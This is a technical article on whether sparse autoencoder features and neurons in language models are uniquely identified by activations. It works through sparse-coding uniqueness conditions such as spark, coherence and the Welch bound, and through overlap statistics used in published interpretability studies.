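# Testing whether the units of a neural network's representation are uniquely identified by activation patterns

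## What it means for a unit to be uniquely identified

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it begins by breaking the network's internal state into parts small enough to describe one at a time. Researchers have proposed several kinds of part, here called units. For each kind, it is open to doubt whether the network's state determines which units it consists of, or whether some other set would account for the same state equally well. The units are uniquely identified if the state determines them. This phrase covers at least three claims, and a set of units can satisfy one without satisfying another.

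### Activation vectors, neurons and dictionaries

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, at each position of that input (in a language model, at each word or word fragment). We can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which the layer of interest produces 512 numbers, so its activation vectors have 512 dimensions.

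The most obvious unit is the neuron, a single entry in the list of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve that word for layers where the architecture makes the entries special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. In other layers, one could rotate the axes and adjust the weights that follow without changing what the network computes. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use the word more loosely, for any coordinate direction.

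Neurons are awkward units because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, whereas a unit whose activating inputs share one meaning is monosemantic.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so the properties cannot each have their own axis. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common in the data, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each property is absent from four inputs in five, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions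 pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition works better when properties are rare because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple counterexample. Suppose two properties are stored along the two axes of a plane, one for each neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both properties, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

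If the meaningful directions are not the axes, an analyst has to find them. A set of candidate directions is a dictionary, and the number of directions, N, is its width. The analyst then writes the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of unit i, fᵢ is how strongly that unit is active, and b is a constant offset. Usually N is larger than the number of dimensions, and then the equation on its own has infinitely many solutions. What gives hope of a single answer is the further demand that nearly all the fᵢ be zero. The sparsity level K makes this demand precise: at most K units may be active at once. Bricken and colleagues point out that this is the problem of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements.

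A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from many activation vectors. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a weight matrix to give each of the N units a score. An activation function then sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU zeroes the negative ones; TopK keeps only the K largest; JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold that the SAE learns for each unit; and BiJumpReLU, which Hu and colleagues introduced, adds a second threshold so that it also keeps strongly negative scores. The decoder multiplies each remaining unit's direction by its score and adds the results. Training brings this sum closer to the original activation vector and, in the ReLU version, also penalises the total amount of activation.

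In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. In each SAE, fewer than 300 units were active per word fragment on average, and the sum reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, while users of SAEs mean a learned unit, which may or may not correspond to such a property. From here on, "feature" means a learned unit.

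### Three questions behind one word

The claim that a dictionary's units are uniquely identified could mean any of three things. It could mean that, given the dictionary, only one combination of at most K units produces a given activation vector. It could mean that each unit's responses over many inputs distinguish it from every other unit. Or it could mean that learning the dictionary again would give the same units.

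An activation vector does not always determine which units were active. For example, a dictionary might contain three directions in the plane, each of length one: d₁ = (1,0), d₂ = (0,1), and d₃ = (1,1)/√2. The activation vector (1,1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and √2 d₃, so it could come from the first two units together or from the third alone.

If only one unit may be active at a time, the ambiguity disappears because no two of the three directions lie on the same line, which leaves √2d₃ as the only decomposition. If two units may be active, the ambiguity returns and affects other vectors too. For example, (2,1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2d₃, and it also equals −d₂ + 2√2d₃ if negative coefficients are allowed. Whether a decomposition is unique therefore depends on the dictionary and the sparsity level together.

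The ambiguity that arises with a diagonal between two axes can also arise when the directions are spread out. Shi and colleagues take three directions at 120° to one another. As long as only one unit is active at a time, with positive strength, a simple ReLU decoder reads its value exactly. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the layer holds the zero vector, just as it does when no unit is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

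A decomposition into units is unique when two different sparse lists of unit activations never produce the same activation vector, a property Hu and colleagues call monorepresentationality. A tester checks for this property by examining the dictionary of unit directions. A theorem guarantees it when the dictionary's coherence (the largest absolute cosine between two different directions) is low enough for the sparsity level, and Hu and colleagues turn that condition into a stability score, q\*.

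Running the SAE and looking at its output doesn't show whether the active units are uniquely identified. The encoder is a fixed function, so it returns one set of active units for every activation vector, even when other sets would fit. Suppose an encoder scores each unit in the example by projecting the activation vector onto that unit's direction. For (1,1), the scores are 1, 1 and √2. A threshold of 1.2 leaves only the third unit active, and the decoder reconstructs (1,1) perfectly from it, but the output doesn't show that d₁ + d₂ also equals (1,1).

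To test whether units can be told apart by their responses, the tester runs many inputs through the network, records how strongly each unit responds to each input, and looks for pairs of units whose records coincide. A common shortcut is to compare only top-activating sets, the k inputs to which each unit responds most strongly. However, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in toy models whose strongest responses nearly all came from one property while their weaker responses mixed in others. Comparing only the strongest responses would overlook this mixture.

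Units can have distinct responses even when some vectors have more than one decomposition, and the reverse is also possible. If the three units are again scored by projection, this time on the vectors (1,0) and (0,1), the first unit gives 1 and 0, the second gives 0 and 1, and the third gives about 0.71 on both. All three response patterns differ, but (1,1) can still be decomposed in more than one way. If the diagonal unit is removed, every vector has exactly one decomposition into d₁ and d₂. But if the data contain only positive multiples of (1,1), these two units respond identically to every input, and an analyst who sees only the responses has no basis for describing them differently. The data may be at fault here, since a wider range of inputs could separate the two units.

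Retraining raises a different problem because the dictionary is also unknown. Shi and colleagues treat reading values through a known set of directions and discovering an unknown set as separate problems with separate guarantees. They also restate a result by Chanin and colleagues that can be shown in two dimensions. If the second of two properties never occurs without the first, the only activation vectors are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). A dictionary of d₁ and d₂ reconstructs all three exactly, as does a dictionary of d₁ and d₃. Within each dictionary, every vector has a single decomposition and the two units respond differently from each other. However, d₁ is active whenever the first property is present in the dictionary with d₂, but only when the first property occurs without the second in the dictionary with d₃, because d₃ alone reconstructs (1,1).

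Training does not obviously favour the more natural of the two dictionaries. On (1,1), the total activation is 2 with the first dictionary and about 1.41 with the second, so a penalty on total activation favours the second, in which d₁ is missing. The construction shows that perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the units are uniquely identified, but Shi and colleagues caution that it covers one narrow family of dictionaries and does not show that the best solution overall has this form.

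To test whether units are uniquely identified, researchers retrain the SAE, typically from a different random starting point, and match the new directions to the old ones. Two sets of units count as the same if they differ only in order, sign or length, none of which affects what a direction can represent. Shi and colleagues report that, in practice, the units recovered depend on the dictionary's width, the training objective and the initialisation.

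### Why the answer matters

Interpretability researchers attach explanations to units, so in the example d₁ might be labelled French text, d₂ legal text and d₃ French legal text. The activation vector (1,1) could then mean that the French and legal units are both active, or that only the French legal unit is. These readings lead to different predictions. On the first, deleting the French unit's contribution should leave (0,1), which still registers legal text. On the second, the French unit was never active, so there is nothing to delete. An experiment on the rest of the network might favour one reading, but the activation vector cannot, and a well-written label for d₁ does not help.

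This ambiguity can be far greater in real dictionaries than with three directions. Hu and colleagues note that a given collection of activation vectors has, in principle, infinitely many possible families of units. They argue that a unit must be distinguishable from other units and combinations before it can carry one settled meaning, but accept that distinguishability alone does not supply the meaning. In their earlier paper, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of SAE features, which split into finer features or merge into broader ones as the decomposition settings change.

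A unit can be uniquely identified without having a single meaning. For example, neurons are coordinate directions at right angles to one another, so every activation vector has exactly one decomposition into them, however many neurons are active. Yet many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like two features of an input, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, although all four are equally valid as directions in space. If this intuition is right, some directions are privileged and a good method ought to find them. The intuition also matters in practice, because a complete list of a network's features would, they suggest, be a significant step towards showing that the network lacks certain mechanisms, such as one for deliberate deception. The list would be considerably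 weaker evidence of this if a second list, with different entries, fit the same activation vectors.

Even a uniquely identified list of features may not describe the network's own parts. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether their features capture the model's computation.

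### The order of the tests

It makes sense to begin with the decomposition question, because the test is easy to run and its result affects how to read everything afterwards. It needs only the dictionary and a count of how many units are active at once. If several combinations of units fit the same activation vector, the recorded responses depend on the encoder's rule for selecting units as well as on the vector. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still give unique decompositions, but the tester should treat the responses with more care.

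The next step is to compare the units' responses, which takes one pass over a set of inputs. This can save work later, because units that always respond together are less likely to reappear in a second training run. In the case where all the data were multiples of (1,1), a new SAE could just as well return the single diagonal direction in place of d₁ and d₂.

Retraining comes last because it takes so much compute. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Shi and colleagues cite two newer protocols that use 500 million word fragments for each dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small language model from Google. A tester needs at least two dictionaries to compare. Relearning neurons takes even more compute, because they are part of the network and the whole network has to be trained again.

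## When one activation vector fixes the units behind it

Whether two different sets of active units can produce the same activation vector is a linear algebra question once the dictionary and the sparsity level K are given. Signal processing researchers answered it in the early 2000s while studying how to build signals from a few elements of a large collection, and their results apply unchanged to activation vectors.

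To keep the formulas short, we give every direction length one and first subtract the constant offset b from the activation vector. A code is the full list of N unit strengths, zeros included, and a K-sparse code has at most K nonzero strengths.

### The exact condition

A set of directions is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, state that every K-sparse code gives a different vector if and only if K is less than half the spark, which means that every set of 2K directions is linearly independent. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits the theorem to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen (2003).

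To prove the equivalence, first suppose two different K-sparse codes, f and g, give the same vector. Their difference h = f − g has at most 2K non-zero entries, and the sum of the directions weighted by h is zero, so those directions form a dependent set of at most 2K. Conversely, suppose such a set exists. Then some weighted sum of its directions is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Splitting the terms between the two sides of the equation, with at most K on each, gives two different K-sparse codes for the same vector. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, which is why the diagonal unit between two axes caused ambiguity as soon as two units could be active.

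Checking the condition directly means examining every set of 2K directions. With 9,216 directions, there are about 300 trillion sets of four (K = 2) and about 10⁶¹ sets of twenty (K = 10). *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes the search for the sparsest solution as combinatorial for the same reason.

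Even if a tester could run this check, passing it would not show that the units can still be identified when activations contain small errors. If directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are drawn at random, any 2,304 of them are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is 2,305 and all codes with up to 1,152 active units are unique. But two directions with a cosine of 0.9999 are also linearly independent, and an error of about 1.4% is enough to turn one into the other. A useful condition therefore needs to include some margin for error.

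### Coherence as a substitute

The dictionary's largest absolute cosine, its coherence μ, provides that margin. Donoho and Elad proved that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and Tropp notes that Gribonval and Nielsen have the same bound. Together with the exact condition, it guarantees unique K-sparse codes whenever

μ < 1/(2K − 1), or equivalently K < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For 9,216 directions, this takes about 42 million cosines, which a computer can get from a single matrix multiplication.

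To see where the threshold comes from, take the difference h between two K-sparse codes for the same vector.

1. At most 2K entries of h are non-zero, and the weighted sum of directions Σ hᵢdᵢ is zero.
2. Let h₁ be the entry with the largest absolute value, and take the dot product of the sum with d₁. The result has to be zero.
3. The first term contributes exactly h₁, because d₁ has length one.
4. Each of the other terms contributes hᵢ times a cosine, which is at most μ|h₁| in size. There are at most 2K − 1 of them, so together they can cancel at most (2K − 1)μ|h₁|.
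5. If (2K − 1)μ is less than one, they cannot cancel h₁ unless h₁ is zero. Since h₁ is the largest entry, all of h is zero and the two codes are the same.

Tropp gives the same argument in matrix form with Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix using the sizes of its entries.

The threshold falls quickly as more units become active:

| Units active at once (K) | Coherence must be below | Every two directions must be further apart than |
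|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 2 | 0.333 | 70.5° |
| 5 | 0.111 | 83.6° |
| 10 | 0.053 | 87.0° |
| 20 | 0.026 | 88.5° |
| 50 | 0.0101 | 89.4° |

(The angles are between lines, so opposite directions count as 0° apart.)

For K = 2, no weaker requirement on coherence alone would guarantee that the vector identifies the units. The four directions from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners are a counterexample. Every pair has an absolute cosine of exactly 1/3, and the four directions sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ − d₄, and two different pairs of units give the same vector. Tropp makes the general point with the same kind of arrangement, which has one more direction than there are dimensions, all equally far apart.

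The guarantee also covers only inputs with one active unit if just two directions out of thousands have an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more. Trained SAEs may well contain such pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that SAE dictionaries often include both a direction and its near-opposite, because ReLU and TopK encoders usually allow only positive strengths. The absolute cosine of such a pair is close to one. If the two are exactly opposite, the activation vector doesn't fix the units even when strengths must be positive, because 2d can also be written as 3d + (−d).

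Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" and proposes a finer measure, cumulative coherence. The cumulative coherence μ₁(m) is the largest sum of m absolute cosines between any one direction in the dictionary and m others. K-sparse codes are unique if μ₁(2K − 1) is below one. If one pair has a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs have absolute cosines of 0.02 or less, ordinary coherence guarantees uniqueness only for K = 1. Cumulative coherence guarantees it up to K = 13, since 0.5 + 24 × 0.02 = 0.98. It uses the cosines already computed for μ, so there is little reason not to use it when a few pairs have large absolute cosines.

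### How low coherence can go

A large dictionary cannot have arbitrarily low coherence, because there is only so much room for directions that are nearly at right angles. For N directions in H dimensions, with N at least H, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √((N − H) / (H(N − 1))).

A dictionary reaches this bound only if all its pairs have the same absolute cosine. Training gives no particular reason to expect that.

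Layer outputs in Gemma-2-2B have H = 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of 9,216 directions, the bound gives μ ≥ 0.0180. The condition for K = 28, μ < 1/55 ≈ 0.0182, can just be met. K = 29 would require μ < 0.0175, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition beyond K = 28, however it was trained. With 221,184 directions, the bound rises to 0.0207 and the limit falls to K = 24. Widening the dictionary further changes little, because the bound levels off at 1/√H, which is 1/48 here.

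Published SAEs often have more active units than this. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with K = 50 and some with K = 20. At 2,304 dimensions, the guarantee cannot hold at K = 50 for any dictionary with more than about 3,000 directions. It is possible in principle at K = 20, but at a width of 9,216 the coherence would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.018 and 0.026. Nelson and colleagues used K = 40 with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, where the limit is K = 15. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs have somewhat fewer than 300 active units on average, and a guarantee at K = 300 with a very wide dictionary would require a layer of roughly 359,000 dimensions.

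The SAEs in Hu and colleagues' earlier paper are sparser. In a comparison of training data, they averaged 8.3 active units on names of people and other entities, 9.4 on Wikipedia text and 9.6 on mathematics problems. The threshold for K = 10 is 0.053, well above the Welch bound for Gemma-2-2B. However, these counts are averages, and K in the theorem is a maximum. Hu and colleagues' stability score q\* addresses this by using quantiles of coherence and sparsity instead of the extremes. It is the highest quantile at which the measured coherence and sparsity together meet the uniqueness condition, so a q\* of 1 means that even the extremes meet it.

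Even a dictionary of random directions falls well short of the Welch limit. Among 9,216 such directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.12, which guarantees uniqueness only up to K = 4.

### What it means to fail the condition

The coherence condition can fail even when no vector is ambiguous. The random directions just described meet the exact condition up to K = 1,152, which is almost 300 times the limit the coherence test gives for them.

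The coherence condition can also be stricter than necessary when the dictionary has special structure. Tropp reports a result of Gribonval and Nielsen that the spark is at least 2/μ for a dictionary combining two orthonormal sets, each consisting of H directions at right angles to one another. In 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence for such a dictionary is 1/48. At that coherence, the general condition covers codes with up to 24 active units, and Gribonval and Nielsen's result covers codes with up to 47.

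Coherence also calls for caution because it depends on the coordinate system, while uniqueness does not. Two directions in a plane with a cosine of 0.9 fail the condition for K = 2, but every vector in the plane still has exactly one decomposition into them. Stretching the plane until they are at right angles reduces the coherence to zero without changing which units make up which vector. A tester may therefore measure coherence in whatever coordinates make it lowest, as long as every direction is rescaled to length one in those coordinates. Hu and colleagues similarly measure cosines with an "atomic inner product" estimated from the activation vectors. The Welch bound holds in all coordinates, however, so the limits of K = 28 and K = 24 still apply.

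The theorems so far also demand uniqueness for every possible vector, including ones that may never occur. For a typical vector, much less is enough. If every set of K + 1 directions is linearly independent, any two different sets of K units span different K-dimensional subspaces, and these overlap only in a subspace of lower dimension. Almost every vector with K active units then has only one K-sparse code. In the tetrahedron, for example, d₁ + d₂ has two codes but d₁ + 2d₂ has only one. Ambiguity there requires the strengths to be exactly equal. (The argument fails for three directions in a plane with K = 2, because those three directions are dependent.)

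An experiment by Nelson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They drew 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and generated each vector from 40 active units. For a random dictionary of this size, the coherence test guarantees uniqueness only up to about three active units. But when they trained their most elaborate SAE several times on these data, separate runs agreed almost perfectly on which units were active, with an average overlap of 0.997 (shared active units divided by all units active in either run). The data were ideal, since the vectors were sparse combinations of a fixed dictionary with no noise. Still, the experiment shows that data can determine the codes in practice even when the coherence test fails by a wide margin.

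### Finding the unique code

A unique code can still be hard to find, since the obvious method is to try every set of K units. The coherence condition μ < 1/(2K − 1) also guarantees that the K-sparse code has the smallest total activation Σ|fᵢ| of all codes that give the vector exactly, sparse or not. Standard methods can therefore find it in a reasonable time by minimising this total, which is known as ℓ1 minimisation.

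The reason is that any other exact code must differ from f across many units. Such a code has the form f + h, where the directions weighted by h sum to zero. By the argument used for uniqueness, no entry of h can exceed μ times the sum of the others, in absolute value. Any K entries therefore hold at most a share Kμ/(1 + μ) of the total size of h, which is less than half under the coherence condition. Switching from f to f + h reduces the total on the K active units by at most their share of h and adds the larger remaining share on the inactive units, so the overall total always increases.

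Tropp proved that orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds under the same condition. At each step, this method adds the unit whose direction is most closely aligned with the unexplained part of the vector, then refits the strengths. He also showed that when two orthonormal sets are combined, orthogonal matching pursuit cannot recover some codes even though they are unique.

SAEs use neither method when they process an input. The ReLU version's penalty on total activation applies only in training, and the encoder then computes all the strengths in one pass. Hu and colleagues give a condition under which one pass is enough to pick out the right units. Suppose the encoder scores each unit by projection and all active strengths are positive, lying between s_min and s_max. Interference from other units can lower an active unit's score to s_min − (K − 1)μs_max and can raise an inactive unit's score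 to Kμs_max. A threshold can separate the two groups if

μ < (s_min/s_max) / (2K − 1).

This is the uniqueness condition multiplied by the ratio of the weakest strength to the strongest. At K = 10 and the lowest possible coherence for 9,216 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the weakest active unit must be at least about a third as strong as the strongest. Even then, the scores that pass the threshold still contain some interference, which Hu and colleagues assume averages to zero in their proof.

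Nelson and colleagues' results on synthetic data suggest that the one-pass encoder is a real limitation. Using an SAE that keeps the 40 scores largest in absolute value, they found an overlap of only 0.49 between the active units of separately trained runs. When they applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the same learned dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. Evidently the encoders often failed to find codes that the dictionaries largely determined. A tester who sees unstable activations should therefore rerun the inputs with a sparse solver before attributing the instability to the dictionary.

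### When the reconstruction is inexact

Everything so far assumes that a sparse code reproduces the activation vector exactly. Tropp points out that this almost never happens for a generic vector, because the vectors that combine only K directions have zero volume in the space. SAEs leave part of the activation vector unexplained, so in practice we need to know whether two quite different sparse codes could fit it about equally well.

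A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at level K, with constant δ < 1, if the squared length of the vector produced by any K-sparse code is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the code's squared strengths. Linear independence requires only that this length is not zero, whereas the RIP sets a minimum for it. Hu and colleagues show that δ is at most (K − 1)μ. For uniqueness, the property has to hold at level 2K, because the difference between two K-sparse codes can have 2K non-zero entries. The tetrahedron shows why level K is not enough. Its directions have the property at level 2, with a constant of only 1/3, but all four sum to zero, so the property fails at level 4.

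Computing the best constant directly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Nelson and colleagues instead restrict the property to sets of units that the data activate together. For each input, they take the 80 units with the highest scores, twice their K of 40, and measure how far the squared lengths of combinations of those directions stray from the ideal. The measure is zero for directions at right angles. On a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, it was 0.183 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.114 for a version that allowed negative strengths and was penalised for high values in training. In 768 dimensions, 80 random directions would score about 0.103. A low value is encouraging but cannot rule out ambiguity, because the measure is an average and one exact dependence among the 80 directions could add as little as 0.013 to it.

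With coherence, the margin for error can be worked out explicitly. Suppose two K-sparse codes f and g both reproduce an activation vector to within a distance ε. The vectors they produce are then at most 2ε apart, and the RIP inequality at level 2K gives

‖f − g‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − (2K − 1)μ),

where ‖f − g‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences in strength. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, established that stable recovery of this kind is possible when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitably structured. Without such conditions, they note, the problem is unstable in general.

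Any unit whose strength in one code exceeds the bound must also be active in the other. For example, suppose K = 10, μ = 0.03, the activation vector has length one, and the codes leave 0.1% of its squared length unexplained. Then ε is about 0.032 and the bound is about 0.10. Ten equally strong units would each have a strength of around 0.3, so all ten would have to appear in both codes. A unit with a strength of 0.05 could be swapped for another. If the codes leave 35% unexplained, as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs may do on average, ε is about 0.59 and the bound is at least 1.18, even when all the directions are at right angles. This exceeds the length of the activation vector, so the bound no longer guarantees that the two codes share any units.

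## How to check whether two units respond to the same inputs

The directions in a dictionary show which units could in principle replace one another. To find out whether two units behave differently in practice, the tester compares their columns in a table of recorded responses, which has one row per input and one column per unit.

Testers measure how much two units' columns overlap, and they need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Checking only whether the columns are identical would be too lenient, because two units with the same meaning would pass as distinct if they disagreed on a single input. Fourteen inputs also allow 16,384 different on-off patterns, enough to give each of 12,288 units its own.

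### Overlap of the strongest responses

The comparison that takes the least compute uses only each unit's top-activating set. The Jaccard index J of two sets is the number of inputs they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 16 that share one input have J = 1/31, or about 0.03. J exceeds one half only if they share at least 11 inputs (11/21, or about 0.52).

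Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, made this comparison for an SAE trained on the last layer of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They left out ten of the 12,288 units because fewer than 16 images activated them. The other 12,278 units form 75,368,503 pairs, of which 16,000 had at least one image in common and 20 had J above 0.5. Pach and colleagues conclude that the learned concepts are highly unique. (They print the share of overlapping pairs as more than 0.03%, but the division gives 0.021%.)

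Whether 0.021% is low depends on how many images there were to choose from. If each unit's set were 16 images drawn at random from n, each image in one set would have a 16/n chance of being in the other, so two sets would share 256/n images on average. When n is large, this is also very nearly the probability that they share any image. Pach and colleagues took the images from the training set, which for these SAEs was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images. The chance rate is therefore 0.020%, or about 15,060 pairs, so random sets would have overlapped almost as often as the real ones did.

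The number of pairs with any overlap depends heavily on the size of the image collection, so we learn little about the units from it. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, random sets would overlap in about 0.5% of pairs, some 25 times as often as with the larger collection.

Chance cannot explain the 20 pairs above 0.5. Among 75.4 million pairs of random sets, we would expect only about one pair to share two images, and the probability that a given pair shares the eleven needed to exceed 0.5 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. The 20 pairs involve at most 40 units, or 0.3% of the dictionary, so units with nearly the same strongest images are rare in this SAE. The cut-off is far stricter than necessary to exclude chance. Three shared images (J = 0.10) would be enough, and a count at that level would also have included partial duplicates.

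However, two units can respond to the same thing and have no top images in common. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images in each category. If two units both respond to koalas but rank the koala images in unrelated orders, their top-16 sets will be disjoint about 82% of the time. To score whether a unit has a single meaning, Pach and colleagues weight every image by how strongly it activates the unit. They avoid using a fixed number of top images because some units are much more specialised than others.

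### Overlap of all the inputs on which units fire

Comparing every input on which the units are active avoids the koala problem. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to test whether Expander SAEs learn different features from ordinary SAEs. In an Expander SAE, each unit's direction has non-zero entries in only d of the layer's dimensions, which saves memory. Both kinds of SAE had 4,096 units, with 64 active at once, and were trained on activations from a 512-dimensional layer of the small language model Pythia-70M.

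For each Expander unit, Mendoza-Smith found the ordinary unit whose firing set had the highest Jaccard index with the Expander unit's firing set. An Expander unit counted as novel if this index was below 0.1 and as shared if it was above 0.5. On 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the SAE with d = 7 had 3,424 novel units and 22 shared ones. With d = 200, it had 2,459 novel units and 57 shared ones.

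These figures suggest that the two kinds of SAE learn mostly different features, but low overlap is also what we should expect from units that rarely fire. If two unrelated units fire on fractions p and q of the inputs, their expected overlap is about

J = pq / (p + q − pq).

The average unit here fires on 64/4,096 of the tokens, or 1.6%, and two unrelated units with that rate would have J ≈ 0.008. If both fired on a third of the tokens, J would be 0.2, too high to count as novel even though they were unrelated. This happens once the units' firing rate exceeds about 18%. In the data, the novel units had median firing rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, while the shared units had medians of 2.5% or more.

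Mendoza-Smith therefore built a null (a comparison showing what chance alone produces) matched on firing rate, by replacing each unit's real firing set with random sets of tokens of the same size. 97% of the random sets counted as novel at d = 7, compared with 85% of the real units. At d = 200, practically all the random sets did, compared with 60% of the real units. A unit can thus count as novel merely because it fires rarely. According to the paper's main text, novelty at d = 7 is well above this null, but the figures in its appendix show that it is below. These figures are evidence that some Expander units overlap with ordinary units more than chance would predict.

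The null does not show how much novelty to expect between two ordinary SAEs. Mendoza-Smith found 68% novelty between SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 85% novelty at d = 7, only the roughly 17 percentage points above that baseline could be attributed to the Expander design. At d = 200, novelty does not exceed the baseline.

Comparing firing sets also has limitations. It ignores strength, so two units that fire on the same inputs get J = 1 even if one responds strongly where the other responds weakly. J is also low whenever one unit fires much more often than the other, even if the rarer unit never fires without it. For example, if a French unit fires on 10% of inputs and a unit for French legal text fires on 0.5%, all of them within that 10%, J is only 0.05 and the French legal unit would count as novel. Dividing the number of shared inputs by the size of the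 smaller set gives 1 and reveals the relationship, so both measures are worth computing.

A more serious problem arises when the SAE's design prevents copies of a unit from firing together. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs divided into smaller networks called experts, with a router that sends each input to just one of them. They found that different experts often learned the same features. Copies in different experts can never fire on the same input, so their firing sets have J = 0. Xu and colleagues detected the redundancy by counting units whose directions had a cosine above 0.9 with that of some other unit.

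They also measured how similar the sets of active units were from one verb to another. The single-expert design scored low, which suggests diverse units, but they call this misleading because many of its units captured similar information. For an SAE of this kind, the tester should bypass the router, run every expert on every input, and compare the units' scores before the activation function sets most of them to zero.

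### Correlation of activation strengths

Pearson correlation takes into account how strongly each unit activates. It is 1 when one unit's activations equal a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

Templeton and colleagues used correlation to check whether their SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. The SAE's input came from a layer that receives input from all the earlier neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a feature could have matched one of them. If the features had merely matched neurons, the SAE would have been of little use, since researchers could have inspected the neurons directly. For a random subset of features in the 1-million-unit SAE, they computed the correlation with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also looked at the best-matching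 neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the neurons and the features.

This is good evidence that most of the features are not copies of single neurons, but the neurons may still carry information about them. Suppose a feature and a neuron are each either on or off, both fire rarely, and the neuron fires whenever the feature does. Their correlation is then about √(p/q), where p is the feature's firing rate and q is the neuron's. If the neuron fires eleven times as often as the feature because it also responds to other things, the correlation is only about 0.3. Many neurons are polysemantic, so we should expect low correlations even where a neuron responds reliably to a feature.

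Pairwise correlation can also miss a unit that depends on several others. If a feature's activation is the sum of the activations of 25 independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each neuron is 0.2, but together they predict it perfectly. To rule this out, a tester can fit a regression that predicts each unit from all the others and check its predictions on new inputs.

The measures can disagree sharply about the same pair of units:

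| Relationship between two units | Top-16 overlap | Firing-set overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, active together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copies in different experts | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| Same firing inputs, unrelated strengths | Near 0 | 1 | About 0.5 |
| One fires only with the other, a tenth as often | Depends on strengths | 0.1 | About 0.3 |
| Unrelated, each active on a third of inputs | Near 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

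(The overlaps are Jaccard indices for a large set of inputs. The correlations in the third and fourth rows assume rare units, with exponentially distributed strengths in the third and on-off responses in the fourth.)

### Inputs on which only one unit is active

A single input gives the clearest evidence when it activates only one unit, because it then distinguishes that unit from every other unit in the dictionary. If every unit has such an input, no two units have the same firing set.

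These inputs can also help identify the directions themselves. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) studied images built by adding parts together. Their separability condition requires each part to have a pixel that is on only when that part is present. This condition and a requirement that the parts occur in all combinations together make the decomposition unique. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) used the same idea for documents that mix several topics. They assumed that each topic has an anchor word, which occurs only in that topic, and gave an efficient algorithm that recovers the topics. An input with only one active unit plays the same role here as an anchor word.

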